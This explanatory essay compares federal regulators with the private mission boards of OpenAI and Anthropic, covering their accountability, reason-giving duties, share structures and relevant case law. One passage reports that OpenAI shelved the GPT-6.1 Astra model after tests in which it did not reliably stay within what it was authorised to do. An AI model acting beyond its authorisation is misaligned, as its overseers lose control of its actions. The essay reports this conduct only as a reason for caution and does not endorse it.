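# Public regulators and private mission boards compared: accountability for decisions that risk catastrophe

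## What is a public regulator, what is a mission board, and to whom does each answer?

A public regulator is a government body that a legislature has empowered to decide whether and how people may carry on a dangerous activity. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A mission board is a private body (a nonprofit board, a trust or a committee of directors) whose task is to hold a company to a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading artificial intelligence developers, each have one. Either kind of body may have to decide about something that could kill a great many people, but the law sets very different requirements for the two.

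Suppose a company has trained a new AI model, and its tests suggest, though not conclusively, that the model could help a competent amateur through several of the hard steps in making a biological weapon. The safeguards stop most dangerous requests, but probably not all, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model.

If a federal agency held that power and said yes, quite a few people could demand to know why. A committee of Congress could summon the agency's head and ask in public. A person whom the release threatened could sue, and if the court accepted that this person was entitled to bring the claim, the agency would have to defend its decision from the file it had before it at the time. A reporter could request the test results, and might get some of them. If a mission board said yes, the company's stockholders could ask questions within limits, an attorney general could ask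 them where the board belongs to a charity, and everyone else could write a letter. (Some AI statutes require reports from the company itself, which is a different thing from an account by its board.)

### Accountability as a relation

Much of the later work on accountability starts from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body that receives the actor's account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or sometimes the press. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

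This narrow definition excludes some things that are often called accountability. Publishing a safety report makes a company more open, which helps, but it doesn't give anyone the power to question the company or act on the answers. A good purpose doesn't make a body accountable either, because a trustee might care more about humanity than any senator does and still answer to no one.

In *Accountability and Institutional Design* (2006), Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, broke accountability into six questions: who answers, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard, and with what effect. Two forms of accountability can differ on nearly all of them. For the release decision, the agency answers to a federal court about whether the decision was lawful and reasoned. The process is a lawsuit on a written record, and the standard comes from the Administrative Procedure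 Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets how federal agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them. If the agency loses, the court can set its decision aside. A company's directors answer to its stockholders, usually in a Delaware court, about whether they kept their duties to the corporation. The standard is far more lenient: under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if the directors made it on an informed basis, in good faith and without a personal stake.

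A mission board is both a forum and an actor in Bovens's relation. It is a forum for the company because it can question executives and, depending on its powers, stop them or replace the directors above them. It is also an actor because it has influence over a decision that may affect millions of people, which raises the question of what forum the board itself answers to.

### The agency and its five duties

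Congress creates an agency through a statute that gives it a task and the power to make binding rules, grant or refuse licences and punish breaches. The agency may not lawfully act outside that grant. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The President nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Congress approves the commission's budget, even though the commission recovers most of its costs from fees on the industry it supervises. Congressional committees hold oversight hearings, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits how agencies do their jobs. If Congress dislikes what it learns, it can cut an agency's budget or rewrite its statute. These are real but rather blunt forms of accountability. Committees rarely examine a single licence, and when they do, it may be because a constituent lost money.

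Other duties attach to particular decisions, and five of them matter for the comparison with private boards.

Reason-giving requires an agency to state its grounds and evidence at the time it makes a decision. Notice and comment requires it to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone, and answer the significant ones before the rule becomes final. Judicial review lets a court set aside a decision that was unlawful or unreasoned, provided that whoever sues has standing, the legal right to bring that claim. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Conflict-of-interest rules include a federal criminal law that forbids officials to take part in matters affecting their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies.

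Each of these has gaps. Notice and comment covers rules, not individual licences, so in the example the public could comment on the criteria for releasing AI models but would have no automatic right to comment on this model. The nuclear statute fills part of that gap by offering a hearing to people whose interests a licence may affect. Classified records stay closed. An agency is harder to sue for declining to act than for acting badly. English and European law impose comparable duties, but from different sources. English judges developed much of theirs from common-law ideas of fairness, while the European Union's treaties require its institutions to give reasons for their legal acts.

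### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and may serve other people's interests only as far as this ultimately benefits the stockholders. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a PBC's board can simultaneously pursue the stockholders' financial return, the good of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that it serves humanity over the long term.

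The Harvard piece says the corporate form allows a board to balance the three interests, while the prospectus cover in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, says the board must. Both descriptions are right, and the difference matters less than it seems, because Delaware's statute attaches no weights to the three. A board could defend holding back the dangerous model by pointing to the people it might hurt, or defend releasing it by pointing to the stockholders or to the patients whom the model's medical research might save. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports a similar complaint from experts, that the company keeps wide latitude to decide what counts as a benefit to society. The corporate form does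 give the board some protection against investors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns them that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even where this lowers the value of their shares in the near term.

The PBC form leaves directors answerable only to stockholders. Directors must balance the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct, among others, but Delaware law gives those people no claim if the directors do this badly. Only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the duty, and the PBC's report on its public benefit, required at least once every two years, also goes to stockholders. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplement the form with another body. OpenAI's PBC sits under an older nonprofit, while Anthropic started as a company and later added a trust.

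### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controls the business. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025), put the Foundation's stake in the company at about 26%, slightly below Microsoft's, with employees and other investors holding most of the rest. Later funding rounds will have changed those figures, but the Foundation's control does not depend on them, because it has special rights to appoint every member of the company's board and to remove any of them at any time.

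Bret Taylor, a software executive, chaired the Foundation's board at the time of the change, and the other directors included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so the people who would have to dismiss a company director for neglecting the mission were largely the company's directors themselves.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board has authority over the release of models. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member and reconstituted it that September without him. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's management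 briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee can delay a release until management has addressed its concerns. Terms that OpenAI settled with California's attorney general in 2025 confirm that the committee can also halt a release outright.

In the release example, the SSC can say no, but it has to explain itself to few others afterwards. It reports to the Foundation's full board. Above the board are the attorneys general of Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They supervise charities on the public's behalf and can investigate or sue, but they enforce only charity law and can choose whether to act. Humanity as a whole is the Foundation's nominal beneficiary but has no claim of its own.

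### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company later added a separate guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold. The LTBT now owns one Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. The share lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, starting with a small number that was designed to grow.

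The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take its trustees to court, but a purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so someone else has to enforce it. Morley and co-authors, who described the design in 2023, write that the enforcers are the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quotes this passage with some alarm. The alarm is understandable, because the Trust exists to check the company and its investors, and they are the parties who can hold it to account.

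The trust has five seats, for trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January. It has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Stockholders, public officials and members of the public have no vote.

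The trustees choose directors and give advice. Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), and NDTV Profit notes that they cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, therefore seems to overstate the Trust's powers when its summary says that the Trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. On this evidence, the Trust would not make the release decision. It could replace directors who had made that decision badly, but only after the model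 was released.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The company had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The prospectus, filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November, sets out the rights of the various shareholders.

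The public bought Class A stock, which carries a claim on the company's profits and one vote per share. Class F is a single share with no claim on profits and 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute that 50.1%. The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share. Any four of the seven who agree can therefore settle a general stockholder vote. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Popular AI. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares together, counting certain options, so outside investors have much less than the remaining 49.9% of the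 vote.

The remaining two classes are N and E. Class N has the same economic rights as Class A but carries no vote except where the law requires one. It goes mainly to strategic business partners. Class E goes to employees other than the founders, has no economic value, and carries a vote only on limited matters.

Class T stock has no vote on general matters, but its holder, the Trust, elects four of the seven directors whatever the other stockholders want. The founders, with their 50.1%, decide the other three seats, so together they and the Trust can fill the whole board.

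The Trust's majority on the seven-member board depends on its fourth seat. According to a news report reposted by HeadTopics, the Trust elects three directors directly but only nominates the fourth, who may break a tie. That director can't be seated or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Consistent with this, Anthropic writes on the prospectus's cover that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the whole filing on Substack calls one of the four seats trickier than the rest. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on a nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls a majority of the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and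 a co-founder, on the committee, which gives a founder a say over the fourth seat.

The Trust's majority was not at full strength before the offering either. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post of 7 October, the Trust had elected three sitting directors and had one seat vacant, while other stockholders had elected three. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

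### Who can overrule the Trust

The accounts differ on this, partly because the rules are split between the company's public charter and a trust agreement that is not public.

The critique that said the Trust might be powerless argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or even abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined an earlier version of the charter and found that changing the provisions on the Trust required a special stockholder threshold and at least 75% of the board. It updated slightly in Anthropic's favour but kept the original concerns. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter did allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other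 classes. Any way of dismantling the Trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement.

The public offering introduced Class F and Class E. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders, voting together with the employees, can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will gain its full power only once enough founders have left. This is a commentator's reading, but it fits the existence of Class E, which would be odd to create unless employees were to vote on something important. Popular AI describes the subject of that vote as "specified protections", while the cover of the prospectus refers only to limited matters. It would be rash to treat the override as settled, or to say that no one can overrule the Trust.

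If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust answers to a forum that can impose consequences on it, made up of the company's leaders and employees. Buyers of Class A shares are not part of that forum, and The Tech Portal notes that they can outvote neither the founders nor the Trust.

Anthropic has also planned for when these special shares lapse. Once most of the founders have gone and Class F with them, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so a new owner could replace the board only slowly. If Class T passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to The Standard. The guardian would then be gone, and stockholders would again have to enforce the balancing duty.

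The table compares a federal agency and the two private bodies on the five duties. It covers only what each body itself owes, not what the companies under them must file with the SEC or report under AI statutes. The entry on the LTBT in court is based on the 2023 description of the trust agreement.

| Duty | Federal agency | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | Yes, with the decision | No public duty | No public duty |
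| Hear the public | Yes, before most rules | No | No |
| Answer in court | To anyone with standing | To attorneys general | To the company and long-term stockholders |
| Open its records | On request, nine exemptions | Yearly tax return | No public filings |
| Keep out those who gain | Criminal law, with waivers | Charity law, internal policy | Trustees without a financial stake |

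## Who must give reasons for a decision, and do reasons make decisions better?

A federal agency that approved the model in the release example would probably have to explain its decision, but a mission board would not. How much this matters depends on when the agency must give its reasons, what they must cover, and whether its lawyers may substitute better ones after someone sues.

### The grounds an agency gives

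An agency's duty to give reasons for its rules begins with the APA. After considering public comments, the agency must include in the final rule "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, according to the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. Agencies now also use these statements to answer significant comments, and the statements are rarely concise. For a major rule, they can fill hundreds of pages.

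The Act requires less explanation for individual decisions. An agency that denies an application must briefly state its grounds, and one that decides after a formal hearing must give findings and reasons. No general provision requires an agency to explain an informal approval. This is the wrong way round for dangerous activities, because approval is the decision that can kill people. Some statutes require reasons for particular approvals, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes agencies to explain more of them, because an unexplained approval is hard to defend in court.

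The agency's explanation must rest on the grounds it relied on when it acted, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the SEC was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud, but it barred them from converting those shares into stock of the new company, as other holders could, and approved a plan that required them to surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down, but it conceded that courts had laid down no such principle for company managers.

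The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the SEC had the power to make such a judgment. But the SEC hadn't made one, and if the Court upheld the order on that ground, it would be making a policy judgment that Congress had given to the SEC. So the Court sent the case back. Courts are less strict with other institutions. An appeal court may affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and as Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007), the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds other than those Congress stated.

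Suppose the agency in the release example approved the model because its safeguards stop most dangerous requests, but the safeguards turned out to be weak. The agency's lawyers could not defend the approval by arguing that a rival's model already gives out the same information. The agency itself would have to reconsider the approval and make that argument with evidence.

Under the APA, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Justice Byron White wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) that an action is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

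The case concerned a 1977 Department of Transportation rule that required carmakers to fit restraints that work without any action by the occupant, either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road-safety agency, had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 it had learned that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that people could easily detach and leave detached. NHTSA decided that the rule might save few lives at a cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

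All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to explain why it did not require airbags, which it still considered effective. Requiring them was the obvious response if detachable belts didn't work, but NHTSA's statement did not discuss that option. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons for rejecting it, but White refused to consider them, citing *Chenery*.

The justices split five to four over the belts. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits had found drivers using manual belts 34% of the time and automatic belts 84% of the time. NHTSA discounted the figures, partly because those cars would not start with the belt undone, and the majority allowed this. But the agency had ignored the fact that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. The majority held that an agency may withdraw a safety rule because of serious uncertainty, but it can't simply cite "substantial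 uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, found the explanation adequate. He added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

White also wrote that an agency reversing itself must give a fuller explanation than one that never acted. The Court later softened this in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), holding that an agency need not show that its new policy is better than the old one. The agency must still acknowledge the change, and it must explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its earlier factual findings.

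English common law, by contrast, imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges have found one in many situations. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), councillors had approved a large housing development in a protected landscape, rejecting their own officers' advice to scale it down. The UK Supreme Court agreed that the permission had to be quashed because the councillors had not adequately explained their decision. A safety committee that overrode its company's evaluators would be in a similar position, except that a court would be unlikely to require it to give reasons.

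### A rule about unlikely catastrophes

An agency can give honest, well-supported reasons for a decision and still leave out a disaster that it thinks improbable. For decades a federal regulation, 40 CFR 1502.22, directly addressed this problem. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to prepare a detailed statement before major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the Executive Office of the President, wrote the regulations on what these statements had to contain, and section 1502.22 covered missing information.

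Under the 1978 version, if important information was unavailable or too expensive to obtain and the agency went ahead anyway, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. In 1983 the council proposed guidance that would have applied this requirement only to impacts above some threshold of probability. Critics objected that unlikely but severe impacts would get less analysis, and the council withdrew the proposal. It later dropped the worst-case requirement itself, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

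Its replacement required the agency to disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible impacts by methods that scientists generally accept. The agency also had to report responsible opposing views. The impacts expressly included those with catastrophic consequences, "even if their probability of occurrence is low" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The analysis had to have credible scientific support, could not rest on pure conjecture, and had to stay within what courts call the rule of reason.

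These conditions were probably sensible for ordinary projects, but they are harder to apply to a new technology. If such a rule governed the release example, tests showing that the model helps an amateur make a weapon would probably count as credible evidence. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test for might count as conjecture, however bad it would be. The rule also did not forbid anything, so an agency could describe a low-probability catastrophe in full and then go ahead.

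The provision was still in force in January 2025, renumbered as 1502.21(d), according to FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information*. That month President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had required the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding regulations. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then withdrew all of those regulations, effective 11 April. The council confirmed the removal without changes in the Federal Register (2026) the following January.

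The council did give reasons, but only about its authority. It concluded that without the 1977 order it had no power to bind other agencies, so removing its rules was not a matter of discretion. It expressly declined to reconsider the substance of its earlier rules. When some commenters complained that it had not properly explained its reversal, it again cited its lack of authority. The government therefore withdrew its requirement to discuss unlikely catastrophes without having to say whether agencies should still discuss them.

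*Chenery* makes this a risky way to justify a reversal. If a court decided that the council did have the authority, the council could not defend the reversal by arguing that the rule was bad, because it never made that argument. The Act still requires the detailed statements, but each agency now writes its own procedures for them and can decide whether to keep anything like the old provision.

### What directors have to explain

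Delaware courts ask much less of a company's directors. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) the state's supreme court described the business judgment rule as a presumption in their favour. Unless somebody rebuts the presumption, a court will uphold any decision it can attribute to a rational business purpose. The court can accept a purpose that the board's lawyers thought of later, whereas *Chenery* bars a court from supplying a reason that an agency never gave.

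The rule has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had agreed to sell their company after a two-hour meeting, relying on a short oral presentation and without having read the agreement. The court held them grossly negligent for failing to inform themselves. A better-informed board could have approved the same sale without explaining its decision to anyone except the stockholders who had to vote on it.

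Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law sets a similar standard for public benefit corporations. When a director balances profit against the public benefit, the law treats the director's duty as met if the decision is informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

Board minutes usually record what the directors decided and which advisers they heard, and a stockholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect them. But the company keeps them private, and lawyers often draft them with future litigation in mind, so they may record little of the directors' reasoning. Trustees' right to withhold their reasons is even older. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), the English Court of Appeal held that trustees need not tell beneficiaries their reasons for a discretionary decision, partly because trustees could not do their job frankly if they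 had to disclose them. The need for frankness is the best argument against a duty to give reasons, and it applies to agencies too, because officials can be just as guarded when they know that a judge will read the file.

The statement a PBC must give its stockholders every two years comes closest to an agency's statement of basis and purpose. Section 366 of the same law requires it to cover the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the board's standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The statute does not require more frequent statements, publication, or an outside standard, but a charter or bylaws can.

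The board therefore both sets the questions and answers them. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in 2026, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, doubted whether people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about public benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, was more hopeful in the same report. He expected Anthropic's stock market listing to bring out a lot more information, because more people would ask for it and the company would want investors' trust. He may be right, and a statement sent to the stockholders of a widely held company won't stay private for long. Even so, a statement every two years about general progress can leave out the decision that mattered. A company could release a dangerous model and accurately report the following year that it met most of its safety objectives.

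### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered it in its responsibilities, but gave no example. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and complaining that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, wrote publicly that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Altman was back by the end of the month, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

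Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of those directors, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The public learned about the memo from his 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, another of the directors, gave further reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said, among other things, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. An agency could have used either account to defend its decision only if it had relied on those grounds at the time.

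The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal, and the firm examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had moved quickly without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

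The summary's account of safety is hard to reconcile with Toner's, unless it counts misleading the board about safety processes as a matter of trust. Outsiders can't settle this without the report. The episode does show that a board can have written reasons and still be unable to use them when its authority depends on other people accepting its decision. It doesn't prove that fuller reasons would have saved the board, since most employees had financial as well as personal grounds for wanting Altman back.

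### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind. The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

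Anthropic explained its decision publicly, unlike OpenAI's board in 2023. It argued that it had hoped its commitments would encourage governments and other developers to follow, that this had largely not happened, and that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones could set the pace. The earlier policy had required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company to publish them with a change log. But the explanation came from the company, and neither the board nor the Trust appears to have published its own.

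Anthropic's decision closely resembles the one in *State Farm*. NHTSA withdrew its rule because the carmakers' plans had defeated the rule's purpose, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it believed its competitors' conduct had defeated the pledge's purpose.

White's first requirement was that the decision-maker explain the change, and Anthropic did. The second was that it consider the obvious alternative. NHTSA never considered requiring airbags, but Anthropic kept a narrower commitment for the case where it is well ahead, so it plainly considered something between the old pledge and none. A court would still want to know whether the company could have chosen other options, such as keeping the pledge only for the most dangerous capabilities or promising a pause of fixed length. White observed in a footnote that NHTSA could have suspended its rule while it studied an airbag requirement.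 Anthropic might similarly have suspended its pledge while it sought agreement with its competitors.

The evidence is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is a forecast about how rivals would behave, how dangerous their models would be and how much a pause would slow the field. It may well be true, but under *State Farm* an agency would have to lay out what it knew about each of these, not just argue that the idea was plausible. In fairness to Anthropic, NHTSA had power over the carmakers whose plans had caused the trouble, while Anthropic has none over its rivals. Requiring all carmakers to install airbags was the obvious solution in 1983, but only a government can impose a requirement like that.

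The legal consequences differ most. The Supreme Court sent the car rule back, and the Department of Transportation then adopted a new one that phased in automatic restraints from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. That rule would have lapsed if enough states had passed seatbelt laws, so the safety campaigners won only a qualified victory. Nobody could have sent Anthropic's policy back and required better reasons. The Trust could have replaced some directors, and a stockholder could have sued, but the business judgment rule would almost certainly have applied to the suit.

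### Two decisions about Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks. It began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave its public account, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Outsiders could therefore examine OpenAI's stated reasons around the time of the decision.

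They learned much less about its successor. At the end of September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This looks like a good reason for caution, but the public learned it from a newspaper, and other developers would benefit from knowing how the model strayed, how often, and what OpenAI would accept as a fix.

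The Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have published anything about either model. It can halt a release, yet there is no public record of whether it approved Astra unanimously, set conditions, or had any part in stopping GPT-6.1. A regulator explains the decisions it has the power to make, but when the company speaks for the committee, readers can't tell whether the committee tested management's reasons or just received them.

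### Does expecting to explain a decision improve it?

Psychologists have studied for decades whether having to give reasons improves judgment, mostly by telling some experimental subjects that they will have to justify their judgments and comparing them with others who won't. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the kind of accountability. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how people reached their judgments and has a legitimate reason to ask.

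The effect of having to give reasons depends heavily on when people learn that they must. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, subjects read the evidence from a murder case, some getting the incriminating material first and others last. Subjects who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Those who found out only after reading the evidence were as biased as those who never had to justify their verdict.

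Accountability can also make judgment worse. When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move towards that view instead of thinking the question through. Once they have committed to a position, they defend it. People who must answer for results may put more money into a failing project to vindicate it, and are more inclined to do so than people who must answer for their method. Lerner and Tetlock also reported that accountable subjects sometimes gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had.

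Judicial review meets these conditions fairly well. An agency knows in advance that it may have to defend a rule, usually without knowing which judges it will get, and the judges will ask about its reasoning more than about the outcome. Judges are weaker on expertise, since few of them can follow a dispute about reactor physics without help. An agency also writes for the President, whose views it knows well. The environmental council withdrew its regulations on instructions from the White House, and its explanation reflects those instructions.

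Mission boards do worse on the same list. The directors who explained the 2023 dismissal did so after they had acted, when people are most likely to defend their decision rather than reconsider it. The SSC reports to fellow directors whose views it presumably knows, and most of them want the company to succeed. However, most of the experiments tested individuals, often students, with little at stake, and none tested a committee deciding whether to release a model that might help kill thousands of people. The research gives reason to expect that a knowledgeable outside questioner would improve such a committee's thinking, but it doesn't show by how much.

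One objection is that stated reasons may have little to do with why a decision was made. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality, and none mentioned its position. If people can sincerely give reasons that did not drive their choice, an agency with a legal department can surely give such reasons for a decision about a reactor.

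*Chenery* itself supports the objection. Justice Hugo Black complained in dissent that the Court could make the SEC use more words but would learn nothing from them. On remand the SEC reached the same result for different reasons, as Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp* notes. Justice Murphy's opinion in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947) upheld that result, so the managers lost their profit despite having won the first case.

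But a reason can be useful even if it isn't the true cause of a decision. A duty to give reasons stops, or at least exposes, decisions that have no presentable justification. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. The Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back, and the question never appeared on the form.

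Giving a reason for one decision also constrains later ones because, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995), it implies that the same reason will count in similar cases. If the SSC approved the model in the release example because its safeguards had stopped 95% of dangerous requests in testing, it would have trouble approving a later model whose safeguards stopped only 80%. The first reason would constrain the committee even if its real motive was to beat a competitor to market, as long as someone outside the company had seen that reason and had the standing to ask about the reason for the second approval.

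## Who is heard before the decision is taken?

A statement of reasons comes with the decision, and by then it may take a lawsuit to change anything, so people whom the decision might harm would usually rather speak earlier. Federal agencies have to hear them before making most rules and before granting some licences, but mission boards don't have to hear them at all.

### From proposal to final rule

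The U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2014) sets out the APA's procedure for making rules. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice states the agency's legal authority and either gives the proposed rule or describes the issues. Interested people can then send in data, views and arguments. After considering these, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. People can also petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, though the agency can refuse.

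The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period. A 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases, but agencies often allow less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to speed up its licensing hearings, allowed 30 days.

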